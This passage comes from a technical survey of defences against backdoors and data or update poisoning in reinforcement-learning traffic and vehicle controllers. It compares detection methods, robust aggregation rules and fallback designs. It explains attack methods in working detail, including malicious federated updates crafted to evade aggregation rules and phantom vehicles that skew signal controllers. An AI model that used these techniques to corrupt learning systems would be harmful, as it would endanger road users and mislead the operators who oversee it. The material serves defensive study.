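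*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as relying on abnormal rewards. Such a method searches for an input that makes the agent's reward collapse, rather than one that produces a particular label. This suits an agent better because reward summed over many steps can reveal harm that comes late. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo and colleagues, 2023) used the same principle for agents that compete with each other, where the reward falls noticeably several steps after the trigger is activated.

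The method fails if the backdoor doesn't lower the reward. An attacker can design a backdoor that keeps rewards looking normal, and in traffic, rewards could look normal without any special effort. The signal backdoor that favours one vehicle may barely change the total delay, especially when few other cars are waiting. As with other selfish attacks, checking the delay on each approach would help.

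### A defence that watches the actions

BehaviorGuard, from May 2026, ignores rewards and doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. It assumes that a backdoor distorts the probabilities a policy gives to its actions, even when the trigger is absent. For an agent with K possible actions, its score at step t is

D_t = ½ Σ_k [(p_(t,k) − μ_k)/σ_k]²

where p_(t,k) is the probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. BehaviorGuard combines the average score over a run with the share of steps that have rare scores. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

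BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the agent is operating. If the score stays above its 95th percentile for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at that point in the clean runs.

Yu and colleagues compared the three defences on simulated games. The figures below are the share of lost performance that each defence recovered. A value above 1 means the defended agent did better than a clean one.

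| Backdoor | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Rewards kept within normal limits | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Trigger spread over four steps | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Trigger spread over the actions of cooperating agents | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

As expected, BIRD and SHINE did worse against normal-looking rewards and triggers spread over time, but they still recovered most of the performance. This suggests Chen and colleagues may have been too quick to rule them out for the driving agents. The comparison comes from the team that built BehaviorGuard, so an independent test would be more convincing.

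The same study adapted some supervised-learning defences to games. In Breakout, a clean agent scored 445 and a triggered one scored 33. Trigger search left the score at 23, while STRIP, which blends each input with others and checks whether the model's response stays suspiciously constant, raised it to 445. A patch in the corner of a screen can survive this blending, but the ring-road trigger probably wouldn't, because it consists of the exact speeds and gap, and blending changes all of them.

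BehaviorGuard also detected backdoored runs well in games. In each of four Atari games, it scored a randomly chosen backdoored run higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. In three competitive tasks, it caught 88–92% of backdoored runs while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Without an extra measure of how quickly the scores change, it caught only 45–52%.

### From games to a junction

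BehaviorGuard wasn't tested on vehicles, and its score could miss an obvious error at a junction. Suppose a controller is always certain of its choice and gives each of two streets the green light half the time. The probability of each action is always 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is therefore 1 at every step, even when the wrong street gets the green light, because the formula doesn't include the number of cars waiting. Real controllers are less extreme, but a backdoor that uses a common action at the wrong time could still be hard to detect.

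The ring-road controller outputs a single acceleration, so there are no probabilities to compare. Yu and colleagues say their competitive tasks have continuous actions, but they also list extending the method's action correction to continuous-action policies as future work.

It is unclear which policy should supply the clean runs. If they come from the suspect policy, observed without the trigger, any distortion that is always present counts as normal. If they come from another policy known to be clean, an operator could use that policy instead of the suspect one.

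BehaviorGuard also chooses the replacement action by time step. This makes sense in a game that starts the same way each time, but at a junction the most common action at step 300 may be unrelated to the cars now waiting. In effect, BehaviorGuard would switch between the learned policy and a fixed-time plan.

With a threshold at the 95th percentile, a city that checked one run every hour would expect 36 false alarms in a 30-day month, even if traffic patterns did not drift. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need recalibrating when conditions change. But if the city recalibrated on live data, an attacker could manipulate the threshold in the same way as a filter that learns from recent reports.

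The team has not tested an attacker who deliberately keeps the score low, leaving that for future work. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that *PolicyCleanse* is also sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argue that adapting would make the backdoor less effective and less stealthy. That argument seems more persuasive for a game, where the attacker wants the agent to lose, than for a signal that only has to favour one van.

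Other defences also work while the agent is running. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) looks for triggers in the network's activations, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses a planning method.

Retraining is an alternative to detection, but its results on games were uneven. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it raised the triggered agent's score in Space Invaders from 114 to 752, above a clean agent's 722, but in Pong only from 2.1 to 3.0, compared with a clean agent's 16.9. Retraining started from the backdoored policy, which may have kept much of what it had learned. A city with a trusted simulator and clean demand data could instead train a new policy from random weights, which would remove the old backdoor. A city that has bought a policy and cannot retrain it depends much more on detection, and no one has shown a detection method that works on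 a traffic signal.

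## Combining updates from many vehicles when some are malicious

In federated reinforcement learning, each vehicle sends the server only an update, a list of proposed changes to the shared network's weights. An operator therefore can't filter false reports out of the states and rewards used to compute the update. A malicious participant doesn't need to falsify any experience, because it can send any update it chooses.

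### How one update can reverse the average

In each round, the server sends the current policy to every vehicle. Each vehicle drives with that policy, often in a simulator, and calculates the gradient, which is the change in the weights that should increase its reward. The server then combines the gradients and moves the shared weights in the resulting direction. The simplest way to combine the gradients is to average them.

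Suppose five vehicles send updates for a network with only two weights:

| Vehicle | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| E (malicious) | −9.9 | −18.9 |

The four honest updates average (1.1, 2.1). Including E's update changes the average to (−1.1, −2.1), so the policy moves in exactly the opposite direction. E can produce any average if it can estimate the total of the other updates. One malicious server could do the same to the GFCL filter described earlier.

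### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits any one sender's influence. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes three common rules.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. The values for the first weight, in order, are −9.9, 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, so the median is 1.0. For the second weight it is 2.0.

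The trimmed mean removes the β highest and β lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. β should be at least the number of malicious senders. With β = 1, the first weight becomes (0.7 + 1.0 + 1.2)/3 = 0.97, and the second becomes 1.93.

Krum selects one whole update. If at most c of the m senders are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − c − 2 closest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. Here m = 5 and c = 1, so the server counts each update's two closest neighbours. B's squared distances are 0.05 to A and 0.18 to D, for a total of 0.23. The totals for A, C and D are 0.39, 0.95 and 0.59, and E's is over 1,100. Krum therefore selects B's update, (1.2, 2.0).

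All three rules work well against an update as extreme as E's, but they do much worse if E copies the lowest honest update. The next table shows only the first weight. The honest average is 1.1 in both rows, but the honest updates are ten times as spread out in the second row.

| Honest updates | Malicious update | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
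| −2.9, 0.1, 2.1, 5.1 | −2.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.23 | −2.9 |

In the first row, the attacker only slows learning. In the second row, the trimmed mean and Krum both move the weight in the wrong direction. Krum does worst because the malicious update is identical to an honest one, which gives the two of them the smallest totals. The plain average does better than the robust rules here. No rule that uses only these numbers could reject the malicious update and keep the identical honest one.

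### Why honest updates differ

How much harm an attacker can do without standing out therefore depends on how much honest updates differ from one another. They differ in supervised federated learning too, for example when junction cameras in different districts record different mixes of buses and lorries, but reinforcement learning gives them more reasons to differ.

Rewards in reinforcement learning can arrive late. In a basic policy-gradient method, the vehicle multiplies the gradient for every action in a journey by the journey's total reward minus a constant, so a single collision at the end changes the contribution of every earlier action. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a discount factor of 0.9995, so a penalty 1,500 steps ahead still counts 47% as much as an immediate one.

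Updates also vary more by chance. Two identical cars with the same policy on the same road can send quite different updates because they try different actions and meet different traffic. Averaging over more journeys reduces this noise, but only by a factor of the square root of their number. It does not remove differences between roads, so a car that follows lorries on a motorway will keep sending different updates from one in a city centre, however many journeys each makes.

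Honest vehicles may also be using different policies. In *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing*, Wang, Esgin and Goudarzi (2026) note that vehicles trained separately in different regions learn different strategies, which work badly when the vehicles cross into another region. Their framework, CRAFT, penalises a local policy for moving far from the shared one. This might also make malicious updates easier to detect, since it should bring honest updates closer together.

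Zhang and colleagues argue that updates vary more in federated reinforcement learning than in supervised federated learning. This seems likely, but their evidence is that defences from supervised learning failed, which could have other causes. A direct test would compare how much updates from non-malicious vehicles vary in each setting.

### Attacks on simulated highway driving

Zhang and colleagues recorded traffic with drones on Interstate 695 in Baltimore and used the data to build a simulated highway. The agents controlled the acceleration of cars between a leading and a following vehicle, and had to stop without a collision when the leading car braked to a stop. Ten agents, two of them malicious, trained for 2,000 rounds. The attacker knew everything about the system, including every honest update. The team then measured the share of more than 50,000 scenarios that ended without a collision.

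| Attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FTI | 12.5% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| MinSum | 10.3% | 13.8% | 100% | 9.5% |
| Adaptive | 14.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 13.7% |

FTI uses an update the attacker chooses to pull the combined update away from its current direction. MinSum keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones by limiting each malicious update's total distance from the honest updates to the largest total distance between any honest update and the others. In the Adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the aggregation rule to move the result as far as possible.

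An agent that trained alone avoided collisions in 89% of scenarios. Most of the federated policies did far worse under these attacks, so an honest vehicle would have been safer training alone.

Of the study's eight main attacks, the median and the trimmed mean each kept a 100% rate against four, and Krum did so against three. The plain average failed against all eight. Each robust rule failed against a different set of attacks, so it is hard for an operator to choose one without knowing what the attacker will do. FedPG-BR, the only rule compared that was designed for federated reinforcement learning, also failed against half of the attacks.

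In the main comparison, every rate was either 100% or below 15%, probably because the scenarios all test much the same skill. In one example, a car under the Adaptive attack kept accelerating after the leading car had started to brake, and a policy that does this will crash in nearly every scenario. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how far an attack changed the policy or how it would perform in more varied traffic.

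The server also ran its own simulated journeys in each round to make the gradients less noisy. These journeys are trustworthy, but they don't undo an attack, because the server uses them to adjust for changes in the policy during the round and still adds the vehicles' combined update in full at every step.

### How SecApp selects updates

Zhang and colleagues' defence, SecApp, has three stages:

1. **Majority filter.** The server keeps an update if more than half of all updates, including itself, are within a distance ψ of it. With ten vehicles, it needs at least five close neighbours.
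2. **Central gradient.** The server averages the updates it has kept and selects the one closest to that average.
3. **Comparison with the previous round.** The server measures how far the central gradient is from the last round's combined update. It accepts every vehicle's update that is no more than λ times as far from the last round's result, and averages them.

SecApp needs no history of individual vehicles, only the previous combined update, so changing pseudonyms doesn't interfere with it.

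With ψ = 1 and λ = 10, SecApp kept a 100% no-collision rate under all eight attacks, and the rate stayed at 100% when four of the ten agents were malicious. It wrongly rejected at most 3.8% of honest updates and accepted at most 2% of malicious ones. It also kept a 100% no-collision rate against two subtler attacks and three backdoor attacks. The median also kept a 100% rate against the three backdoors, but their triggers worked in 6–10% of cases, compared with about 3% for SecApp.

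The team also tested SecApp on edge caching, where ten base stations learn which content to store, a task closer to the service placement problem described earlier. Without an attack, the caches served about 77% of requests, and SecApp maintained that level under all eight attacks. The trimmed mean maintained it under six, including the Adaptive attack that had defeated it on the highway.

These results depend heavily on the two settings. On the highway, only one of the four tested values of ψ (1) and one of the five tested values of λ (10) worked against every attack. With ψ = 0.1, the no-collision rate fell to 82% even without an attack, because the filter rejected too many honest updates. With ψ = 5, the rate fell to 35% under the MinSum attack. The edge-caching experiments used ψ = 5, so a value that works for one controller may not suit another. An operator would have to choose the settings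 before knowing which attack to expect.

The third stage appears to matter most. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the second and third stages and averaged every update that passed the majority filter, the no-collision rate fell below 30% under seven of the eight attacks. At least one of those seven greatly amplifies its malicious updates, so the majority filter should have rejected them. The team doesn't explain this result, so it is worth reproducing before anyone relies on their account of why SecApp works.

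### What SecApp's guarantee requires

Zhang and colleagues prove that SecApp converges if fewer than half of the agents are malicious. A device that joins under several Sybil identities counts as several agents towards this limit. The honest vehicles' updates also have to be similar. If four of ten vehicles are malicious, all six honest updates may need to be within ψ of one another to pass the majority filter.

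The proof also requires the central gradient to stay close to the previous round's result. If d is the distance between them, the condition is

λ ≤ (ψ − d)/d

With the tested settings, d can be at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Above that limit, the third stage can let malicious updates back in, because it reconsiders all the updates, including those the majority filter rejected. Suppose the previous result for one weight was 1.0, but traffic has changed and eight honest vehicles now send 2.0. The central gradient is 1.0 away from the previous result, so SecApp accepts anything up to 10 away, from −9 to 11. If two malicious vehicles send −9, the average is (8 × 2 − 2 × 9)/10 = −0.2, and the weight moves the wrong way.

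In the Adaptive attack, the attacker knew SecApp's rule but didn't defeat it, so perhaps honest updates changed little between rounds in these tests. They could change much more on a road where drift is common. An operator who uses SecApp should record d in every round and treat a sudden increase as a reason to hold the update back.

Even when all its conditions are met, the proof promises rather little. It bounds the size of the gradient of the expected reward L at the final weights w, which would be zero if no small change could improve the policy:

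E‖∇L(w)‖² ≤ 8τ[L(w*) − L(w₀)]/(Tξ^(1/3)) + 16ψ² + 512σ²V/ξ

Here w₀ and w* are the starting and best possible weights, T is the number of rounds, ξ is the number of journeys each vehicle simulates per round, and τ is a constant. σ is the largest possible difference between the gradient from any single journey and the true gradient, and V grows slowly with the number of vehicles and journeys.

Running more rounds shrinks only the first term. With ten vehicles, 512 journeys each and ψ set by the theorem's formula, the other two terms add up to about 17.7σ². The final gradient could still be up to about 4.2σ, more than four times the largest error the proof allows in a single journey. Each vehicle would need about 12,400 journeys per round to bring this limit down to σ. Even a zero gradient wouldn't guarantee safe driving, because a policy can be poor even when no small change would improve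 it.

The assumption about σ is perhaps the hardest to meet on real roads. It requires every honest gradient to be a noisy estimate of the same true gradient, so honest updates get closer together as vehicles simulate more journeys. The value the theorem gives for ψ shrinks at the same rate. But if six vehicles drive on a motorway and four in a city centre, their updates settle around two different values, and with enough journeys the majority filter will reject all four city vehicles. Increasing σ to cover the difference between roads would make the guarantee weaker still.

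### An attack on the update's direction

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that malicious agents can do more damage than they did in earlier attacks. Those attacks were designed to move the combined update as far as possible, regardless of its direction. Changing an update from (1, 0) to (3, 0), for example, moves it by 2 but leaves the policy learning in the right direction. Changing it to (0.6, 0.8) moves it by only 0.89 but turns it by 53 degrees. The Normalized attack is therefore designed to turn the combined update as much as possible, and then to adjust the size of the malicious updates so that they get past the aggregation rule.

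The team tested the attack on three standard control tasks with 30 agents, nine of them malicious. None of the tasks involved vehicles on a road. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, the attack cut the score of a policy trained with FedPG-BR from 500 to 101. In a lunar-landing task, it cut the score of a policy trained with median aggregation from 219 to −33. The attacker in these tests could see every agent's update. When the attacker could see only the malicious agents' updates, the attack was weaker but still cut FedPG-BR's pole-balancing score to 243. The attacker also has to know which aggregation rule the server uses.

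### Voting between groups of vehicles

Fang, Wang and Gong's defence divides the agents into separate groups by hashing their identity numbers. Each group trains its own policy using a robust aggregation rule such as the median. Each policy then outputs an action, and the controller takes the most common one. For continuous actions, such as acceleration, the controller uses the geometric median, which is the value with the smallest total distance from all the outputs.

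The proof resembles the earlier guarantees from data partitions, but it divides agents into groups instead of trajectories, so one malicious agent can change at most one vote. The tests used five groups, so even a unanimous vote is provably safe against only two malicious agents.

The tests had nine malicious agents out of 30. If each group has six agents, a given group has only a 9% chance of containing no malicious agent, so on average about 4.5 of the five groups contained at least one. When each group used a robust rule, the defence still scored about as well as ordinary averaging did without an attack. When the groups used plain averaging, it remained vulnerable. The voting proof alone therefore can't explain the good results, which depend on the same kind of robust rules that failed when all 30 agents trained together.

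An operator would need 19 groups to guarantee a unanimous decision against nine malicious agents. With 30 agents, most groups would have only one or two members, which defeats the purpose of learning together.

For continuous actions, the guarantee limits how far an attack can shift the result:

shift ≤ 2w(K − n)/(K − 2n)

K is the number of groups, n is the number of malicious agents, and w is the largest difference between any group's proposal and the combined action before the attack. For example, if five groups all propose accelerations within 0.5 m/s² of the combined value, two malicious agents could shift that value by up to 3 m/s², which could turn firm braking into a gentle slowdown.

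This defence has another problem in vehicular networks, where vehicles change their pseudonyms. If the server assigns groups by hashing the pseudonym, a malicious vehicle can land in a new group each time it changes, and over a long training run it could corrupt all five groups. A device with 20 valid certificates could probably join all five at once. The server therefore needs a stable identifier for each device, which pseudonyms are designed to hide. It could group vehicles by district instead, but then the policies would learn different behaviour and agree less often, which would shrink the guarantee.

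Fang, Wang and Gong also tested agents in different environments, but they varied the environments only by adding a little random noise to the rewards. This difference is much smaller than the one between a motorway and a city centre.

### Encrypted updates

CRAFT, the October 2026 offloading framework, instead has vehicles encrypt their updates so that eavesdroppers and curious edge servers can't read them, and sign them so that nobody can alter them on the way. Wang and colleagues report that this adds 6.4% overhead. But as with signed position messages, a compromised vehicle can put a valid signature on a malicious update.

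Encryption may make malicious updates harder to reject. CRAFT uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The server can average encrypted updates fairly easily, but to find a median or run Krum it has to compare them, which takes much more computation. An operator who needs both privacy and robust aggregation should check that the encryption scheme can run the aggregation rule fast enough.

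### How much of the failure comes from reinforcement learning

Robust aggregation rules had already failed in supervised learning. In 2019, Fang and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained with one such rule, Krum, and raised its error rate from 11% to 75%. They pointed out that the rules' guarantees hold only up to constant factors, so a guarantee can be met even when the model is useless. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploit the same weakness in reinforcement learning.

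Data poisoning can also harm vehicles that combine updates without using reinforcement learning. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, 94 simulated vehicles averaged their model weights with their neighbours' to train a supervised detector of malicious messages. When an attacker changed the labels of all malicious training examples on 25 well-connected vehicles to benign, the detector missed about 55% of malicious messages. With 70 vehicles attacked, it missed about 85%.

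That attacker corrupted only the training data, and averaging gave some protection. When one vehicle trained alone, a backdoor in about 10% of its data fooled its model 94% of the time. When the vehicles trained together, backdoors in the data of ten vehicles fooled the models only about 20% of the time on average. Averaging protects much less against an attacker who can send any update, as the two malicious agents on the simulated highway showed.

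Recovering from a poisoned round is harder in reinforcement learning because the shared policy determines what honest vehicles experience next. In supervised federated learning, honest participants keep their data after a poisoned round, so their next updates correct the model. If a poisoned round leaves a driving policy that brakes too late, honest vehicles spend the next round in near-collisions and learn little about normal driving. Their updates may also become more varied, which would make malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

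The evidence suggests that both kinds of learning share the basic weakness and that reinforcement learning probably makes it worse. We don't yet know how much worse, because none of these studies tested the same rules and attacks on both. Minghong Fang co-wrote the 2019, 2025 and highway studies, so tests by an independent team would be especially useful.

For now, an operator may gain more from choosing participants carefully than from choosing the best aggregation rule. If only the operator's own edge servers or signal controllers can send updates, an attacker who has compromised a car can't send arbitrary ones. False reports from cars can still corrupt the data those machines train on, but they give the attacker much less control over the resulting updates.

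## Testing the defences and keeping control during operation

Before a controller goes into service, the operator should find out what happens when some of the reports it learns from are false.

### An acceptance test

The test needs a simulator and the complete system, including the agent, its filter, its retraining schedule and any rules that override its decisions. Two identical copies receive the same traffic, but only one receives false reports. The operator should decide on the largest acceptable loss first, and then take six steps:

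1. Measure what happens to real vehicles. If 100 real cars wait 30 seconds each and 50 phantoms report no wait, the reported average is 20 seconds, and more phantoms would make the controller look even better. Al Mallah and colleagues left fake vehicles out of their averages because they don't exist.
2. Vary the share of false reports, starting from zero. In the placement example, tests at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would all have shown no harm, because the agent stopped moving the service only at 41%. Without a test at zero, the operator won't know what the defence costs on an ordinary day.
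3. Let the attacker adapt to the defence, as Saleh and colleagues recommend. In that example, an attacker who gradually shifted the filter's predictions needed only 42% of the vehicles instead of 73%. The tester should also try crude attacks, which can do just as much harm.
4. Run the test long enough for honest traffic to change. If the GFCL test in Beijing had stopped after seven rounds, nobody would have seen the filter collapse. The run should include weekends, roadworks and at least one retraining.
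5. Report results separately for each approach, and for pedestrians and vehicles that send no reports. If 5% of drivers use a side street and their average wait rises from 10 to 60 seconds, the overall average rises by only 2.5 seconds.
6. Keep measuring after the false reports stop, until the attacked copy does as well as the other one. A test that ends with the attack would miss the lasting error in the placement example, where the agent never returned to the better server.

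Traffic demand also affects the result. With 20 phantoms per lane in Cologne, the average wait rose to about three times its normal level when demand was 20% above usual, but to seven times when it was 20% below. A tester who tried only the rush hour would underestimate the relative harm.

For the sixth step, running the recovery twice, once with learning on and once with the weights frozen, helps show whether the attack changed the weights.

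### Evidence that vehicles can't falsify

During operation, nobody knows which reports are false, so the operator needs evidence from other sources. The easiest test is whether the reports are physically plausible. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking how fast a queue grows. If a lane can receive one car every two seconds, its queue can grow by at most five cars in the ten seconds between decisions. This check would catch ten phantom cars that appear at once, but not ten that arrive over 20 seconds.

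Płaczek and Bernas (2016), in *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks*, combined plausibility rules with observations from other vehicles. Their controller gives each vehicle a trust level and ignores its data if that level falls to zero or below. Four rules change the level:

- Two cars that appear to swap places within one lane both lose trust.
- A car loses trust if it passes a red light or stops at a green one, and gains trust if it obeys the signal.
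- A car gains trust if its speed is close to what the road ahead allows, and loses trust otherwise.
- A car gains trust if a trusted vehicle's sensors detect it where it claims to be, and loses trust if they don't.

The simulation covered 16 junctions with a conventional adaptive controller, so it doesn't show how the rules affect learning. Together, the four rules recognised 90% of the false data and 96% of the genuine data, and delay was only 1% higher than without an attack. The neighbour rule was also accurate on its own, but the order and signal rules, each used alone, barely reduced the harm. In heavy traffic with few false vehicles, the speed and neighbour rules together caused more delay than no detection.

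These results probably overstate how well the rules work. The runs lasted just ten minutes, and the phantoms appeared at random places and moved at constant speeds, so they didn't behave like cars approaching a signal. An attacker who wants a longer green light would make the phantoms queue at the red light, and the signal rule would then raise their trust. Trusted phantoms could also raise each other's trust. If three honest cars fail to detect a phantom but five other phantoms report detecting it, its trust rises by two points.

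Roadside sensors avoid this problem, because someone with a radio can't create more of them. Suppose vehicles' reports show 20 cars leaving during a green light, but a detector at the stop line counts eight. The other 12 were probably phantoms, or cars the detector missed. The mismatch appears too late to change that green light, but it can still be used to protect the agent's learning. The operator can hold each record for one signal cycle and add it to the replay memory only if the counts agree.

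Radio signals provide another check. Płaczek and Bernas describe earlier methods that estimate a sender's position from its signal strength and compare that estimate with the position given in the message. If one parked van sends messages for 20 phantom vehicles, all 20 signals come from the same place.

The controller's record of its own decisions can also help reveal an attack. In Cologne, the controller changed phase at 82% of decisions without an attack, 54% with 10 phantom vehicles per lane, and 42% with 20. Vehicles can't edit this record, but a real change in traffic might lower the rate of phase changes too.

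Vehicular standards respond to misbehaviour mainly by having the sender investigated. ETSI's specification TS 103 759 (2023) defines how vehicles and roadside stations report suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority. The authority can then investigate, and the credential system can revoke the sender's certificates. A signal controller has to decide within seconds, so it can't wait for this process. The operator needs separate checks, and should also arrange to be told of later revocations so that it can search its training logs for messages from the affected senders.

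### How many trusted measurements are enough

If an operator could verify every report, it wouldn't need the reports. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows theoretically that far fewer checks can be enough in a bandit problem. This is a simpler task than reinforcement learning because the learner repeatedly chooses between a few options and its choices don't affect later conditions.

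One of their methods verifies every reward while the learner compares the options. It then commits to the best option and ignores all later rewards, so false ones can't change its choice. The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, however much the attacker falsifies. They also proved that no method can fully recover if the number of checks grows more slowly than this.

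In the placement example, the two servers have average delays of 24 and 10 ms. If delays always lie between 0 and 40 ms, the gap Δ is 14/40 = 0.35 of the range. With n independent measurements of each server, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of choosing the wrong one to

e^(−nΔ²)

To keep this probability below 1/T, the operator needs n = ln(T)/Δ² measurements of each server, which is 113 for a million decisions and 151 for 100 million.

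A smaller gap takes many more measurements to detect. If the servers differed by 1.4 ms instead of 14, the operator would need about 11,300 measurements of each for a million decisions. A fixed number of checks therefore can't guarantee full recovery against an unlimited attacker, because two options could be too close for those checks to separate. Rangi and colleagues proved that in the worst case the total loss is at least proportional to T√(K/B), where K is the number of options and B is the number of checks, so quadrupling the checks only halves this bound.

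*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) extends the theory to cooperating learners. Even if an attacker corrupts a constant fraction of all the feedback, the team can recover by pooling its verified measurements, and the total number it needs still grows roughly logarithmically. Edge servers could share the work of checking in this way, but the proof assumes that each option has the same average reward for every learner, which wouldn't be true of two districts with different base stations.

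Shi also concludes that sharing raw samples can multiply the harm by the number of learners, while sharing running totals doesn't. This seems doubtful as a guide for operators because, in the model, both methods appear to give every learner the same averages. The difference may come from how the proof counts corrupted samples.

Neither result covers a DRL controller. The proofs assume that average rewards stay fixed, but when they drift, old measurements become less useful. A signal controller also has to compare its options in many traffic states. Repeating the 113 measurements for each of two options in 1,000 states would take 226,000 measurements, before accounting for the delayed effects of each action. Rangi and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work.

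Spot checks are more practical for detecting an attack than for replacing the training data. If 10% of reports are false, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false report. If 1% are false, the operator needs 299 checks for the same chance. The attacker must not be able to predict which reports the operator will check, and the operator must get the true values from its own equipment.

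### Stopping the damage and undoing it

If the evidence suggests poisoning, the operator should first stop the agent from learning, so that new false reports cannot change the weights. This causes little disruption in the short term because the controller keeps its current policy. The operator should also preserve the replay memory and logs for investigation.

The next step is to restore a policy from before the attack. This works only if the operator has kept old versions and can estimate when the false reports began. If the operator saves a copy every week and the attack may have started three weeks ago, the newest safe copy could be almost four weeks old. The operator must also restore the critic and replay memory from the same date, or retraining would start from contaminated data. The restored policy is still as vulnerable to false reports at run time as it was before.

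Removing suspect records from the replay memory stops the agent from learning from them again. The operator also has to remove the record before each one, as in the earlier example of a false queue length. But the false records still influence the weights and the data collected since.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected training data without full retraining. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) requires the result to have the same probability distribution as if the deleted user had never interacted with the agent. The expected computation is ρ√(ln T) times that of retraining from scratch, where T is the number of episodes and ρ is a setting that controls the learner's stability. With a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, deletion takes about 4% of the computation needed for retraining. A smaller ρ reduces this further but can make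 the agent learn less efficiently.

This method won't repair an ordinary traffic controller, because it needs an environment that doesn't change, a table of states, and an agent specially designed to add noise from the start of training. The definition also treats a user's data as the responses to every possible sequence of actions, whereas a traffic log contains only the responses to the actions the controller took.

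For agents trained on logs, *TrajDeleter* (2024) proposed an approximate method for forgetting selected trajectories. The agent then needs further training on the remaining data, because forgetting can make its policy unstable. *UBA-ORL* (2026) examined how an attacker could use such a forgetting step to activate a backdoor.

Supervised learning has some of the same problems. *MUBox* (2025) found that success in removing poisoned data varied significantly with the type of attack, even when the model's owner knew which examples were poisoned. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) addresses the harder case in which the owner has found only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining from scratch then fails because the remaining poisoned examples can plant the trigger again. For a traffic controller, discarding all data from the suspect period is therefore safer than deleting only the records a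 filter flagged, though it may also remove rare and useful experience.

### When to switch to a simple controller

An operator can also switch to a controller that doesn't learn. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design that combines a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies this design to agents that learn during operation, because nobody can fully verify a policy that keeps changing.

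For traffic, how much performance is lost by switching depends heavily on which simple controller takes over. The following figures are average waits in seconds from two simulations, which used different networks and measured waiting time differently.

| Simulation | Learned, no attack | Learned, under attack | Simple controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, 2026 | 5.3 | 27.2 | 38.9 (fixed-time) |
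| Artificial grid, 2020 | 101.9 | 199.6 | 154.3 (actuated) |

A fixed-time controller follows a set plan, while an actuated one uses detectors to extend or end a green light according to demand. In Cologne, switching to the fixed-time plan would have increased the average wait even during the strongest attack that used only realistic false reports. In Al Mallah and colleagues' grid, switching to actuated control would have reduced the average wait.

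Let u be the average wait under the learned controller without an attack, a the wait under attack, and f the wait under the fallback. If the probability that an alarm is correct is q, switching reduces the expected wait when

q > (f − u)/(a − u)

In the grid, this threshold is 52.4/97.7, or about 54%. In Cologne it is 33.6/21.9, or 153%, so even a fully reliable alarm would not justify the switch on average waiting time alone. An operator might still switch to protect a badly affected approach. A poisoned controller might also do worse than the one in Cologne, whose weights were frozen.

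The Cologne study doesn't give a result for actuated control, which might have made a better fallback. Kwesiga and colleagues point out that researchers often compare learned signals mainly with fixed-time plans, although actuated control is usual on real roads. An operator should measure how well its own fallback performs before relying on it.

The fallback also needs different inputs from the learned controller. In a separate simulation of downtown Montréal, Al Mallah and colleagues attacked actuated signals that received messages from vehicles. The time drivers lost rose by about 23 seconds at one junction and 34 seconds across three. An actuated fallback that reads the same false reports may therefore offer little protection, whereas one that uses detectors in the road would be harder for a vehicle to mislead.

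The monitor that decides when to switch to a backup controller may also be vulnerable to false data. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) mentions a 2024 design that switches to a fixed cycle when the quality of observations drops. This suits a broken sensor, but phantom cars with valid signatures may look like good data. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that guarantees for such monitors usually assume perfect measurements or random errors. If an attacker can falsify the monitor's inputs, it may be unable to tell when to switch.

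Two other approaches keep the learned controller running. In the first, Al Mallah and colleagues used game theory to decide what percentage of the vehicles on each road to count, without trying to identify which ones were fake. This reduced the lost time by about 49% under attack but made performance about 25% worse without one. If the 49% refers to the 97.7 seconds that the attack added, leaving the defence on permanently would be worthwhile only if attacks were under way more than about a third of the time. It makes more sense to activate it when the operator suspects an attack.

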